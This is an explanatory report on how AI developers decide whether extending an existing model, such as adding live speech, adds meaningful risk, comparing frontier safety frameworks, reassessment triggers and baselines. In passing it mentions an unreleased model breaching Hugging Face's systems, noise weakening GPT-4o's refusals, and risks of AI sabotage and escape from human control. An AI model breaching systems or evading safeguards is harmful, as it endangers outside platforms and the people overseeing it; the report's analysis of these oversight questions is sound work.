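# Judging which extensions of an existing AI capability add meaningful new risk

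## What is being judged, and what counts as meaningful risk

In its *GPT-4o System Card* (August 2024), OpenAI concluded that giving GPT-4o a voice did not meaningfully increase the four kinds of danger it tracks under its safety rules: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and models acting on their own. People could already use GPT-4o through text, so the question was what risk speech added.

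Developers face the same kind of decision whenever they extend a model already in use. An extension is a new way of using a model's existing core abilities, and it leaves the model's knowledge and reasoning roughly unchanged. It may add a modality (a kind of input or output, such as speech, images or video), real-time conversation, more languages, or a longer context length, which is the amount of material the model can take into account at once.

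A more capable model, by contrast, can do things its predecessors could not, whatever interface people use to reach it. For example, OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, reports that the model Astra can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

Real releases mix new formats with gains in ability. GPT-4o was a new neural network that OpenAI trained on text, images and audio together. OpenAI reported that it matched the earlier GPT-4 Turbo on English text and code, did significantly better in other languages, and improved on 21 of 22 medical tests. On one set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, accuracy rose from 78.2% to 89.4%. The voice mode still counts as an extension, because OpenAI had first released GPT-4o with text output. But anyone who judges such a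 release has to separate what the new format adds from what the better model adds, or they will mistake a gain in ability for a change of format.

### Four things an extension can change

An extension can change how dangerous a model is even if the model's knowledge stays the same. *CENTRY* (2026), a paper on estimating AI risk continuously, argues more generally that a model's risk may shift with the conditions of its deployment. Four of those conditions matter here.

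An extension can change what the model can do. For example, adding speech to a text model lets it say a birthday greeting aloud as well as write one, but the underlying technique can also copy a particular person's voice from a short recording. OpenAI identified impersonation fraud as a danger of voice copying and restricted GPT-4o to preset voices.

Extending a model to a new language can change who can use it. A shopkeeper who writes no English gains a useful assistant once the model works well in her language, and so does a swindler. In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), which it applied to GPT-4o, OpenAI described non-programming work such as translation as a sizable bottleneck for cyberattackers. But it rated help with that work as low risk, on the grounds that the skills are not very specialised.

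Speed and cost can change too. GPT-4o answered speech in 320 milliseconds on average, about the pace of human conversation, and outside developers paid half as much to build on it as on GPT-4 Turbo. A dental practice could use such a system to answer its phone all day, and a scammer could use one to run a fake helpdesk without hiring callers. OpenAI emphasized price more than exceptional skill in its 2023 rules when it compared a model with ordinary human powers of persuasion to "a large, very cheap, and moderately skilled workforce".

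Finally, an extension can change how well existing safeguards work. Safeguards are measures that reduce misuse, such as training a model to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, monitoring users or limiting access. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-4o's refusals carried over well from text to speech, with scores for avoiding unsafe answers of 0.99 in text and 1.0 in audio. But OpenAI made the test audio with text-to-speech software, and it acknowledged that such audio may not capture background noise or people talking over one another. It also saw anecdotal evidence that background noise, echoes and interruptions weakened the model's safety behaviour. The near-perfect scores are therefore weak evidence of how well the safeguards work in noisy places.

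These effects can change risk in opposite directions, so counting new features is a poor way to judge how much the risk has changed. For example, preset voices made voice generation much less useful to impersonators than it would otherwise have been, but it was still fast and cheap.

### From risk to marginal risk

Risk combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be, a definition that *CENTRY* takes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The paper then treats AI risk as the expected magnitude of harm. For a single kind of harm with a known size, that is probability multiplied by severity. Marginal risk is the risk that something adds beyond a stated baseline, and the baseline is the situation with which one compares it:

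*marginal risk = expected harm with the extension − expected harm in the baseline*

Marginal risk depends on the baseline used for comparison. Speech may add little risk in a world full of voice-cloning tools but a good deal compared with the same model without speech, so a claim about marginal risk needs to state its baseline. Subtracting the baseline risk also implies more precision than the evidence supports. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report from an industry body whose members include Google, Meta and OpenAI, says that estimates for severe AI risks are mostly qualitative. Where numbers exist, they often come from expert consultation rather than historical data.

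Because the numbers are weak, assessments rely heavily on threat models, which describe who could cause a harm, by what steps, and where an AI model would help. Frontier Model Forum members either start from a catastrophe, such as an attack with a biological weapon, and ask how AI might enable it, or start from something a model can do and ask how people might abuse it. However, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that most organisations do not systematically list misuse scenarios.

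Testers use a threat model to choose the steps at which to look for uplift, which is how much more a person can do with an AI model than without it. For GPT-4o, OpenAI randomly assigned biology experts and novices to groups that answered questions relevant to creating a biological threat. Some had only the internet, some had GPT-4o, and some had a research version trained to answer dangerous questions without refusing. The research version matters because refusals may conceal what a model can do, and a determined user may find a way past them. Risk also depends on how many people would use the uplift to cause harm, so a small improvement for a great many fraudsters may add a lot of risk, while a large one adds none if the people who get it would never attempt an attack.

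Developers base decisions on these measurements by setting capability thresholds, levels of ability at which stronger safeguards are required. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which replaced the 2023 rules, has two, High and Critical. A High model significantly increases the risk of severe harm by existing routes, while a Critical model opens a new kind of route with no ready precedent. For instance, a model is High if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in making known biological threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. Such thresholds mostly describe what a model can do or help someone do, so halving its price or speeding up its replies may not change its level, even where that matters to a criminal.

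Residual risk is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. OpenAI called the residual risk of unauthorised voice generation in GPT-4o minimal, because in internal tests its detector caught every meaningful departure from the approved voices. Residual risk is easy to confuse with marginal risk, which is the risk an extension adds. An extension can add a serious danger that safeguards then almost remove, and if a developer reports only the residual risk, outsiders cannot tell how much depends on the safeguards.

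Developers usually make such claims in a system card, the report they publish on a model's tests, risks and safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues describe adoption of this kind of documentation as uneven.

### Frontier safety frameworks and who decides under them

OpenAI's rules are an example of a frontier safety framework, which is a set of rules a developer publishes for assessing and limiting severe risks from its most capable models. Anthropic and OpenAI published early versions in late 2023. By November 2025, at least 12 companies had published or announced one, according to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). The frameworks concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and autonomous behaviour by models. If a model crosses a threshold, the developer must add protection before going further.

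How much risk is acceptable is harder to decide, and the same update found no clear method for deciding it. Companies often reveal their limits only through actions such as restricting access or delaying a release. Many of the measures were also voluntary. Part of the field is now subject to law, and in May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) to explain how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. This document is separate from the Preparedness Framework, which the company still calls the foundation of its approach. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it would revise the Preparedness Framework to reflect more capable models and the environments in which they operate.

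Under the 2025 rules, test results go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel whose members OpenAI's leadership appoints for one-year terms. The panel reviews the evidence and recommends what to do. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision, including whether to accept any residual risk, and can do so without the panel. A board committee oversees the process, and the board may reverse a decision. The panel may ask independent experts for an opinion but is not required to.

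OpenAI has also changed its release rule. In 2023 it could deploy only models it rated "medium" or below after safeguards. Since 2025 it may deploy a model with High capability if safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm.

The decision still requires judgment. OpenAI writes that test scores inform a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". In August 2026 it concluded, from test results and expert assessments, that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. It applied its strictest research security to the model and later, after further evaluations, stated that Astra met the threshold. The same test results would lead to different decisions depending on whether a developer treats a failure to rule out danger as grounds for caution or waits for proof.

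### How much harm counts

Whether an added risk is meaningful depends on the level of harm in question. Each framework sets its own level for severe harm, the damage it is meant to prevent. The Frontier Model Forum found no standard figure across developers and cited the British government's risk register for comparison.

| Document | Harm to people | Economic damage |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (Beta), 2023 | Severe harm or death of "many individuals" | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
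| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, 2025 | Death or grave injury of thousands | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, 2026 | More than 50 deaths from a single incident | $1 billion from a single incident |
| UK National Risk Register, "catastrophic" level | More than 1,000 deaths | Tens of billions of pounds |

In each row, either kind of harm alone meets the threshold. The financial thresholds in OpenAI's two current documents differ by a factor of a hundred or more. OpenAI says it wrote the 2026 document to meet legal requirements, while the 2025 Preparedness Framework expresses its own approach and may define catastrophe differently. The company says the higher 2025 threshold helps it give the worst risks attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work covers many lesser harms. If an extension helped cause a cyberattack that cost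 $5 billion and killed nobody, the damage would be several times the 2026 threshold but far below the 2025 one.

Fraud fits neither definition well. Suppose a new voice feature led to a million extra successful scams a year, with an average loss of $2,000 (both numbers are invented). The victims would lose $2 billion a year in total, but the largest single incident might cost only a few thousand dollars. Sexual deepfakes, which are fabricated intimate images of real people, fit even worse, since they can wreck a person's life without causing a death or a large financial loss. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) covers AI-generated content and criminal activity in a separate section from cyberattacks and biological weapons. According to AI Governance Tracker's summary of the findings, AI's role in scams, fraud, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery is well documented.

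OpenAI's 2025 criteria are a further obstacle. To qualify for the closest tracking, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe and impossible to realise with older tools, and its harm must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Losses that build up over a million separate phone calls would be hard to fit within these criteria.

Whether a framework covers persuasion depends on where the developer draws these lines. OpenAI's 2023 rules included it, and their "medium" level explicitly mentioned help to typical scammers. In April 2025 OpenAI removed the category because it did not meet the new definition of severe harm. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would instead rely on its terms of service and on monitoring after release. Five months later Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its framework, though only at "severe scale". OpenAI's 2026 document then brought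 manipulation back for legal purposes, with an approach that the company calls exploratory.

The 2024 conclusion about voice was narrower than it may sound. OpenAI based its persuasion rating on whether GPT-4o could shift political opinions, and did not test whether it could persuade someone to hand over their savings. In the same system card, OpenAI addressed fraud by impersonation separately from the four ratings, through the preset voices and the detector.

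## Deciding whether an extension needs a fresh risk assessment

A developer that adds speech to a text model has usually assessed the text model already, so it must first decide whether that assessment still holds. Repeating the full assessment for every new feature would be slow. Anthropic used to allow about a month for comprehensive tests and the decision that followed. Frontier safety frameworks therefore contain triggers, conditions under which the developer must assess a model again.

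One case helps to compare the triggers. Suppose a company has assessed a text model and put it on the market, and now wants to let people talk to it live. One program turns the caller's speech into text, the unchanged model answers in text, and another program reads the answer aloud. (GPT-4o was different, because OpenAI trained a new network on audio.) This design is a hard test for the triggers because it changes only how people reach the model.

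### Capability triggers

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, had the most precise trigger. From May 2025 until February 2026, it required Anthropic to carry out a comprehensive assessment when a model was "notably more capable" than the last one assessed this way. This meant either a rise of at least fourfold in "effective compute" on automated tests in risky fields, or six months' worth of fine-tuning and better elicitation (testers' efforts to bring out a model's full ability). A senior employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, could also order one at their discretion. Otherwise, in the policy's words, "no further testing is necessary".

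Effective compute expresses a model's performance as an amount of training compute. If a new model does as well on the tests as the old one would have done with four times the training compute, effective compute has risen fourfold, whether the gain came from more chips or better methods. Anthropic said that how to measure effective compute was an open research question.

The choice of comparison model matters as much as the fourfold threshold. Suppose each update to a model raises effective compute by half. A company that compared each version only with the previous one would never have to reassess, because no single update comes near a factor of four. Anthropic compared each version with the last model it had fully assessed. By that measure, the third update reaches a factor of about 3.4 and the fourth about 5.1, so the fourth requires a new assessment.

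Anthropic based the six-month limit on calendar time because it had no good way to measure the effect of improved elicitation. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) reports that it once finished a round of tests three days late because it had used the time to improve its elicitation, and that it then doubled the interval from three months to six to avoid rushed work. This is the best argument against requiring a fresh assessment for every new feature, since constant testing may lead to worse tests.

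Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dropped both numbers. Under version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, the company publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model that it determines is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. The relevant risks are chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems in sensitive positions, and automated research. The policy does not quantify "significantly". For models that Anthropic uses only internally, the trigger is a significant increase in risk. An extension that made a public model significantly riskier without making it more capable would meet the internal standard but not the public one.

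Like the old policy, the newer one has a time-based backstop. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report on all its publicly deployed models every three to six months, however little they have changed. But each report only has to describe the situation on a chosen date up to 30 days before publication. If a feature launches the day after that date, it could be about seven months before a report has to cover it.

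Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, also bases this decision on capability. Google does a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model. It repeats the assessment for a later version only if that version has "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance" and Google believes the increase could "materially undermine the justification" for accepting the model's risks.

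Google runs a "material capability change assessment" whenever it completes a round of post-training, the later stage of training that refines a model's skills and behaviour. Staff look at the model's provenance (which earlier model it came from), size, modality and scores on general benchmarks. They may also run lighter versions of Google's tests for dangerous abilities. Like Anthropic's old policy, Google's framework compares each new model with the last fully assessed version, so small gains between full assessments add up.

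Of the three companies, only Google names modality in its trigger. This helps in judging extensions, but modality is one of several clues to whether capability has risen, and a new modality does not by itself require a full assessment.

### Whether the old assessment still applies

OpenAI's trigger depends more on whether its earlier findings still hold. The 2025 Preparedness Framework covers any new or updated deployment with "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" whose risks an existing Safeguards Report does not address. Its examples include letting customers fine-tune a model, releasing its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) and adding "significant new features", if the change leaves an existing report "no longer reasonably applicable".

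The Capabilities Report contains the results of tests for dangerous abilities. The Safeguards Report describes how severe harm could come about, which measures guard against it, and how well they work. Because the decision depends on both reports, an extension can require a new assessment even if the model is no more capable than before. For example, if all the evidence in a Safeguards Report comes from typed requests, OpenAI would have to consider whether that evidence also holds for spoken ones.

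It is unclear how broadly this applies, because the new-features clause is only an example of the general rule about reaching a threshold. Adding speech will not turn a model with little knowledge of biology into one that can guide a novice to a weapon, so for a model far below the thresholds there may be nothing to reassess. The clause matters more for a model that OpenAI already rates High. Such a model is on the market only because of its safeguards, and speech could undermine the evidence that they work. In doubtful cases, the Safety Advisory Group, OpenAI's internal review panel, decides whether the framework applies.

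When an extension involves some retraining, the developer also has to decide whether to test the retrained model. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, complained that the company's 2025 framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, Fortune reported. A footnote in the framework exempts fine-tuned, distilled (a smaller model trained to imitate the original) and quantized (stored with less precise numbers) versions of models below the High threshold. These versions ordinarily need no additional safety measures unless there is reason to believe that capability has risen significantly. The framework does cover updates with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability", which partly answers Adler, but a developer that skips the tests is unlikely to notice an unexpected increase. If OpenAI fine-tuned a model to work in a new language, it would need to run at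 least a brief test before relying on the exemption.

OpenAI may change this wording when it revises the framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the revision was under way in August 2026, after one of the company's unreleased models breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. At the start of September, OpenAI was still judging Astra by the 2025 definition of Critical cyber capability.

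### What the law adds

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53, passed in 2025) requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The report must list the languages the model supports and the modalities of its output. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk.

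The Act does not define "substantially modified". It leaves large developers to explain in their own frameworks how they decide, which gives them a good deal of control over their own duty. Google uses its two conditions to make this decision. OpenAI's governance framework, which it wrote to meet legal requirements, does not use the phrase "substantially modified". The duty is also mainly to disclose, so how much new testing supports a report depends on the developer's framework.

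The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has a broader trigger, at least as OpenAI applies it. In its governance framework, OpenAI commits to completing a new risk assessment and then updating its report on a model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the model's risks "has been materially undermined". Its three examples are further post-training that materially changes what the model can do, uses or integrations into OpenAI's systems that materially increase risk, and a serious incident.

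OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It can skip the update if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer". This last category comes from an appendix to the Code and is meant for models that pose no more risk than one a developer has already assessed. The exemption for unchanged capabilities could cover many extensions, but OpenAI must still update a report once a new use has undermined it.

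Between full assessments, OpenAI may run lighter evaluations when it releases an updated model or has reason to believe that a model's risks have changed. These optional evaluations would suit an extension well, since they take less work than a full assessment and can show whether one is needed.

### Live speech under each rule

None of these rules clearly requires a prompt reassessment when an unchanged text model gains live speech.

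| Rule | Main trigger | Result for live speech |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Fourfold effective compute, or six months of improvements | Compute test not met; assessment due within six months anyway |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Public model "significantly more capable" | Not met; the model still appears in the next Risk Report |
| Google, April 2026 | Greater capability that undermines the case for accepting the risk | Discretionary, and easy to miss |
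| OpenAI, April 2025 | Significant new features that make a report inapplicable | Discretionary; strongest case if the model is rated High |
| California, SB 53 | "Substantially modified version" | Unclear |
| EU Code, as OpenAI applies it | Basis for accepting the risk materially undermined | Discretionary; depends on whether speech adds material risk |

Google could easily miss the change because its routine check follows a round of post-training, and this change involves none. If its staff did look, they might well count live conversation as a meaningful new capability, but they would also have to believe that it undermined the case for accepting the model's risks. The most plausible argument is that a live voice might persuade people more than text does, which would increase the risk of harmful manipulation, a risk Google tracks.

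Under California's law, one can argue either way about whether adding speech substantially modifies the model. The Act treats output modalities as something the public should know, and the product now produces sound. But the model still produces only text, which separate software reads aloud, so a lawyer for the company could reasonably argue that nobody has modified the model at all.

The wording of the EU trigger fits better, because connecting a model to speech software is an integration. But the integration must also materially increase risk, and the company would need an assessment to find out whether it does. A developer that expects no increase can skip the assessment, and will then have no evidence that it was wrong.

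The result would be quite different if the company had built speech into the model by training it on audio, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. OpenAI's framework covers every frontier model it plans to release. Google would assess a new frontier model before its first release and check a retrained version after post-training, including for changes in modality. California's law also covers new frontier models. Yet a caller might be unable to tell the two products apart, and a swindler could use either to run a fake helpdesk. So whether the rules require a new assessment depends heavily on how engineers added the voice, which may have little to do with the harm that voice could cause.

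### What capability triggers miss

For some severe risks, it makes sense to base the decision on capability. A person who wants help with a biological weapon can type the question, and hearing the answer aloud will rarely make it more useful. If the typed answers were not dangerous, the spoken ones probably are not either, and new biology tests would take specialists away from testing more capable models.

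The argument is much weaker when an extension changes who can use a model. The expected loss from a type of fraud is roughly the number of users multiplied by the share who attempt it, their success rate and the average loss per success. As an invented example, suppose a model has 20 million users, one in 10,000 tries to defraud someone with its help, 5% of those attempts succeed, and each success costs a victim $2,000. The expected loss is $200,000. If a telephone service adds 10 million users who behave in the same way, the expected loss rises by half to $300,000, even though the model's score on every capability test is unchanged.

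Capability tests are even less informative about safeguards, because developers deliberately run them on versions that rarely refuse, like the research version of GPT-4o. The results therefore don't depend on how well the safeguards work. OpenAI's 2025 framework makes testing such versions standard practice, and Anthropic's 2025 policy also required tests without safety mechanisms.

Suppose a model refuses 99% of harmful requests when people type them and 90% when people speak them over a bad telephone line (these numbers are also invented). Harmful requests would succeed ten times as often over the phone, but a capability test run without refusals would show no change. This is a reasonable worry because OpenAI reported anecdotal evidence that noise and interruptions weakened GPT-4o's safety behaviour.

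Developers have other reasons to review safeguards, but most take effect late. OpenAI promises a review if it finds reasonable evidence that its safeguards are not working as expected, which may mean waiting for misuse. Anthropic's 2025 policy required the company to reapprove its stronger safeguards at least once a year. Under the current policy, Anthropic must either keep to the protections described in a Risk Report or report noteworthy changes, generally in a later Risk Report. It also promises to make a strong attempt to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase risk. That promise could apply to speech before launch, but only if someone at the company recognises that speech affects the protections.

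It would be more reliable to write down in advance what an assessment assumes. OpenAI already does part of this. When it accepts a model's risks under its governance framework, it documents the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons might no longer hold. For a text model, the company could record that users type their requests, that they need an account, that it tested refusals only in writing, and that a filter checks each answer before the user receives it. Adding live speech would contradict at least two of these assumptions, and staff could see that without first guessing whether the risk had gone up.

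They could then repeat only the tests that relied on those assumptions, for example by having people speak the requests that testers had previously typed. If the results were noticeably worse, they could order a full assessment. This would avoid the constant testing that Anthropic found counterproductive, and would also work for a new language or a telephone service. The obvious weakness is that the company chooses which assumptions to record and may leave out the inconvenient ones. Publishing the list with the system card would at least let outsiders notice what was missing.

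## Choosing what to compare the extension with

A developer that decides to assess an extension must next choose a baseline, and the choice can settle the verdict before anyone runs a test. Take again the company that wants to let people talk live to its text model, and suppose it also improves the text model in the same release. Its testers estimate that a swindler working alone would take in $200 a day with the new product. They then estimate what he would take in with the tools he might use instead. (All these numbers are invented.)

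| Baseline | Daily takings | Increase with the new product |
|---|---|---|
| The world before capable AI | $100 | 100% |
| The developer's last release, text only | $125 | 60% |
| The improved text model without speech | $160 | 25% |
| A text model plus specialised voice-cloning software | $190 | 5% |
| The best product from any other company | $196 | 2% |

If the company accepts increases of up to 10%, it can launch under either of the last two comparisons but not under the other three.

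The 25% figure measures the effect of speech alone, because the two products differ in nothing else. Comparison with the last release gives 60%, but about half of that comes from the better text model. The 100% figure includes all the help AI has given the swindler, even help he would keep if the company cancelled the launch.

The two low figures assume that a swindler already uses voice software or a rival's product, or would readily switch to one, but many would not. If one swindler in five would otherwise use the specialised software and the rest would make do with the text model, their average takings without the new product are $166, and the launch raises them by about 20%. A company that points to existing voice-cloning software therefore needs evidence that criminals would use it.

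### The baselines companies use

OpenAI measures dangerous capabilities mainly against fixed dates. It uses 2021 as the baseline for biological threats and as the example date in its "net new" criterion, which requires that a harm be impossible with older tools. For AI that speeds up AI research, the baseline is 2024.

Under the "net new" criterion, an outcome counts as new if nobody could previously have achieved it at that scale, with that kind of perpetrator or at that cost. An old crime that AI makes far cheaper can therefore count as new, although it must still meet the other criteria, including severity.

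Anthropic uses a later date in its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the threshold if a well-resourced team could use it to do work that would otherwise require one of a small number of world-leading specialists. A footnote gives, as an example of "otherwise", a world with only the best AI models of 2023. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, during the two years between the companies' dates, so any help the chatbots of 2023 could give counts towards OpenAI's threshold but is part of Anthropic's baseline.

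Google uses different baselines at different stages. Its misuse thresholds are based on the harm a model adds compared with a world without generative AI. But once a model has crossed a threshold, Google may consider what other public models can do when deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, Google reasons, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". Google could therefore find a model dangerous enough to need safeguards but still judge it safe enough to release because similar models are already public. Google does not list rivals' models among the considerations for systems that could automate AI research.

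Comparison with competitors is common. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit in London, found it in at least six of the thirteen safety frameworks published by October 2025, though some of the references are only implicit. Meta's wording goes furthest, because a model meets its critical threshold only if a catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model". Read literally, this could mean that neither of two equally dangerous models meets the threshold, since an attacker denied one could use the other.

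*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reviews frontier safety policies and finds that developers do not consistently specify whether the baseline they compare against includes modern AI.

None of the baselines above is the same model without the new feature, which is understandable in rules written for whole models. But if OpenAI added speech to a model it already rated High in biology and compared it only with the tools of 2021, the rating would be High both before and after, and OpenAI would not learn whether speech had added risk.

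### A six-step method

The most detailed public method for working out marginal risk comes from the debate over open models, whose weights anyone can download. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) adapted it from threat modelling in computer security. Most of the method's six steps change when it is applied to an extension.

| Step | For an open model | For an extension |
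|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat | Name the misuse, who would attempt it, how, and with what resources | Also say where the new feature would help |
| 2. Existing risk | Harm that people already cause without open models | Harm that people already cause with the unextended model and other tools |
| 3. Existing defences | Spam filters, laws, removal of content by platforms | Also the developer's own safeguards, which the extension may weaken |
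| 4. Evidence of marginal risk | What open models add, given those risks and defences | What the feature adds to the same model |
| 5. Ease of defending | New defences that society could build | Also limiting, monitoring or withdrawing the feature |
| 6. Uncertainty and assumptions | How models, attackers and defences may develop | Also whether criminals would really use the alternatives |

Kapoor and colleagues examined two cases, one of which was automated searches for software flaws. Attackers already had good tools for this before open models arrived, and defenders could use the same tools to find and repair the flaws first. The researchers knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully automated such searches with open models, and they judged the marginal risk low.

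They reached the opposite verdict on fabricated sexual images, although that harm also had a long history. People had made such pictures with Photoshop for years, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 of them with older techniques. But users could adapt an open image model to depict a specific person, and after that almost anyone could operate it. There were already real victims, and defence looked hard. The case shows that an extension can add risk even when people could already do the same thing, because doing it used to take skill and time, and far fewer people did it.

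The 2024 cybersecurity judgement now looks weaker. Kapoor and colleagues assumed that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved, and they stated this assumption, as step six requires. By September 2026, OpenAI had found that Astra met its Critical threshold for cyber capability. Astra is not an open model, so this does not directly refute the judgement, but the assumption should be checked again before anyone reuses it.

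Few assessments are this complete. When Kapoor and colleagues applied their six steps to seven earlier studies of misuse, they found gaps in six of the studies, though they stressed that an incomplete study is not necessarily wrong. More than two years later, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reported that most evaluations still did not systematically compare models with existing tools.

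The method should work better for extensions than for the open models it was made for. A developer controls both versions of its product and can compare them directly. It can also withdraw a feature, which isn't possible with model weights that people have already downloaded. But being able to withdraw a feature reduces risk only if the developer notices misuse quickly, so step five should include how the developer would detect it.

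The method's limits also apply to extensions. Kapoor and colleagues point out that it covers only known kinds of risk and provides no way to weigh risks against benefits. It could help a company estimate how much fraud live speech would add, but not decide how much extra fraud to accept for the sake of blind customers who need speech. It also doesn't settle which baseline to use. The researchers allow comparisons with several baselines, including hypothetical ones, so two teams could follow all six steps and still disagree.

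### How small increases add up

Any baseline that moves with each release has the flaw already seen with effective compute: small increases add up unnoticed. Suppose a company blocks every release that raises risk by more than 10% over the previous one, and that each release raises it by 5%. After ten releases, risk has grown by a factor of

*1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63*

If a company compares each release with the previous one and rejects any that raises risk by more than 10%, a series of releases that each raise it by 5% will all pass. After ten of them, risk is 63% higher than at the start. If the company compared each release with the original product instead, it would stop at the second, which brings the total increase to 10.25%. Ten releases that each came in just under the limit would multiply risk by about 2.6.

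Extensions are especially prone to this because a developer may add speech one month, images the next and a dozen languages after that. Each time, "the same model without the extension" includes everything added before. This baseline is the best one for isolating the effect of a single feature, but one of the worst for tracking the combined effect of all the additions.

Weak measurement makes the problem harder to see. Testers can rarely estimate a severe risk to within 5%. If their trial is too small to detect a rise of that size, they will usually find no significant difference. They may miss ten such rises in a row, report each result accurately, and still wrongly conclude that the risk had stayed level.

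This calculation is simplified, since some extensions may add no risk and defences may improve between releases. If each release added 5% of the original risk, rather than 5% of the latest level, the total rise would be 50%. But a company that compares each release only with the last cannot tell which of these cases it is in.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline "could easily lead to an exponential growth in risk", and recommends that developers never compare a model only with other models. Ziosi and colleagues add that shifting baselines can hide a rise in total risk across the industry. Williams and colleagues note that even the developers' own Frontier Model Forum has acknowledged the danger of "risk creep".

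### When the baseline is a competitor

Comparison with rivals adds a further problem, because a company can use it to justify weakening its own safeguards. It can argue that if a rival already offers a similar model with little protection, criminals will use that one, and strict safeguards elsewhere will only add expense. That expense can be considerable. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%.

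Williams and colleagues set out three conditions that must hold for misuse to stay level when a company lowers its safeguards to match an equally capable rival. Criminals must know about the rival's risky model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. GovAI's researchers consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold.

All three look doubtful for extensions. A new feature appears in a product that millions of people already have open, while the rival's version may require a new account or some technical skill. Tools also work well together, so a scammer might write a script with one company's model and have another company's product speak it.

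Some harms grow with each new AI system, even if every criminal can switch freely between systems. Williams and colleagues observe that when chatbots give dangerous medical advice or worsen users' mental illness, the total harm depends on how many people use such systems. A second careless product therefore adds harm by exposing more people. For the risk that an AI system escapes human control, their example is two models that each carry a 1% chance of disaster and together carry a chance of nearly 2%.

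Standards could erode in two ways. In a "race to the bottom", one careless company weakens its safeguards and the others quickly follow. In the slower "boiling frog" scenario, each company makes cuts to its safeguards that look small and defensible on their own, and nobody notices how much the total risk has grown. Both can happen without bad faith or a mistake in any single assessment.

Other industries seldom reason this way. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax its safety rules because a competitor has had more deaths. European transport regulation does use a relative baseline, but as a minimum standard that requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the best existing ones. The same rule would suit extensions because it would stop a company from using the worst product on the market as its baseline.

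### Whether the companies' rules answer the objection

OpenAI anticipated part of this criticism. Section 4.3 of its 2025 framework allows the company to lower the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. Fortune reported at the time that OpenAI would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had released a similar one. To use this clause, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival has done and conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's, and share information to support that claim.

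These conditions are a reasonable defence against a race to the bottom. If every company had to remain more protective than the rival it cited, none could cite a rival to justify becoming the least protective. But a company could still weaken its safeguards until they were just above the weakest. Risk could also build up slowly, because OpenAI puts no number on "meaningfully" and ten increases of 5% might each pass, though the public announcement would let outsiders count the changes. Confirming what a rival has done is also hard, since companies keep many of their safeguards secret, and Williams and colleagues found that no framework explains how to do it.

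OpenAI could also bypass the conditions in section 4.3. Under the preceding section, the Safety Advisory Group already considers the "baseline risk from other deployments" whenever it judges whether safeguards are sufficient, and the framework doesn't require OpenAI to announce how much this counted. A rival's weak safeguards could therefore influence an ordinary launch decision without OpenAI invoking section 4.3.

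OpenAI's better answer to the objection is to measure biological capability against a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021. A model therefore does not drop below High when competitors catch up, though OpenAI can still gradually loosen its safeguards.

Anthropic relies more on disclosure and on who must approve the decision. Each Risk Report must analyse the absolute risk that remains from each threat, and Anthropic promises to admit when a model poses significant risk even if its own share of the industry's total risk is small. If Anthropic considers the industry-wide risk high and justifies going ahead partly by comparison with others, it must explain the comparison, the benefits of continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body, must approve the report as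 well as the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer.

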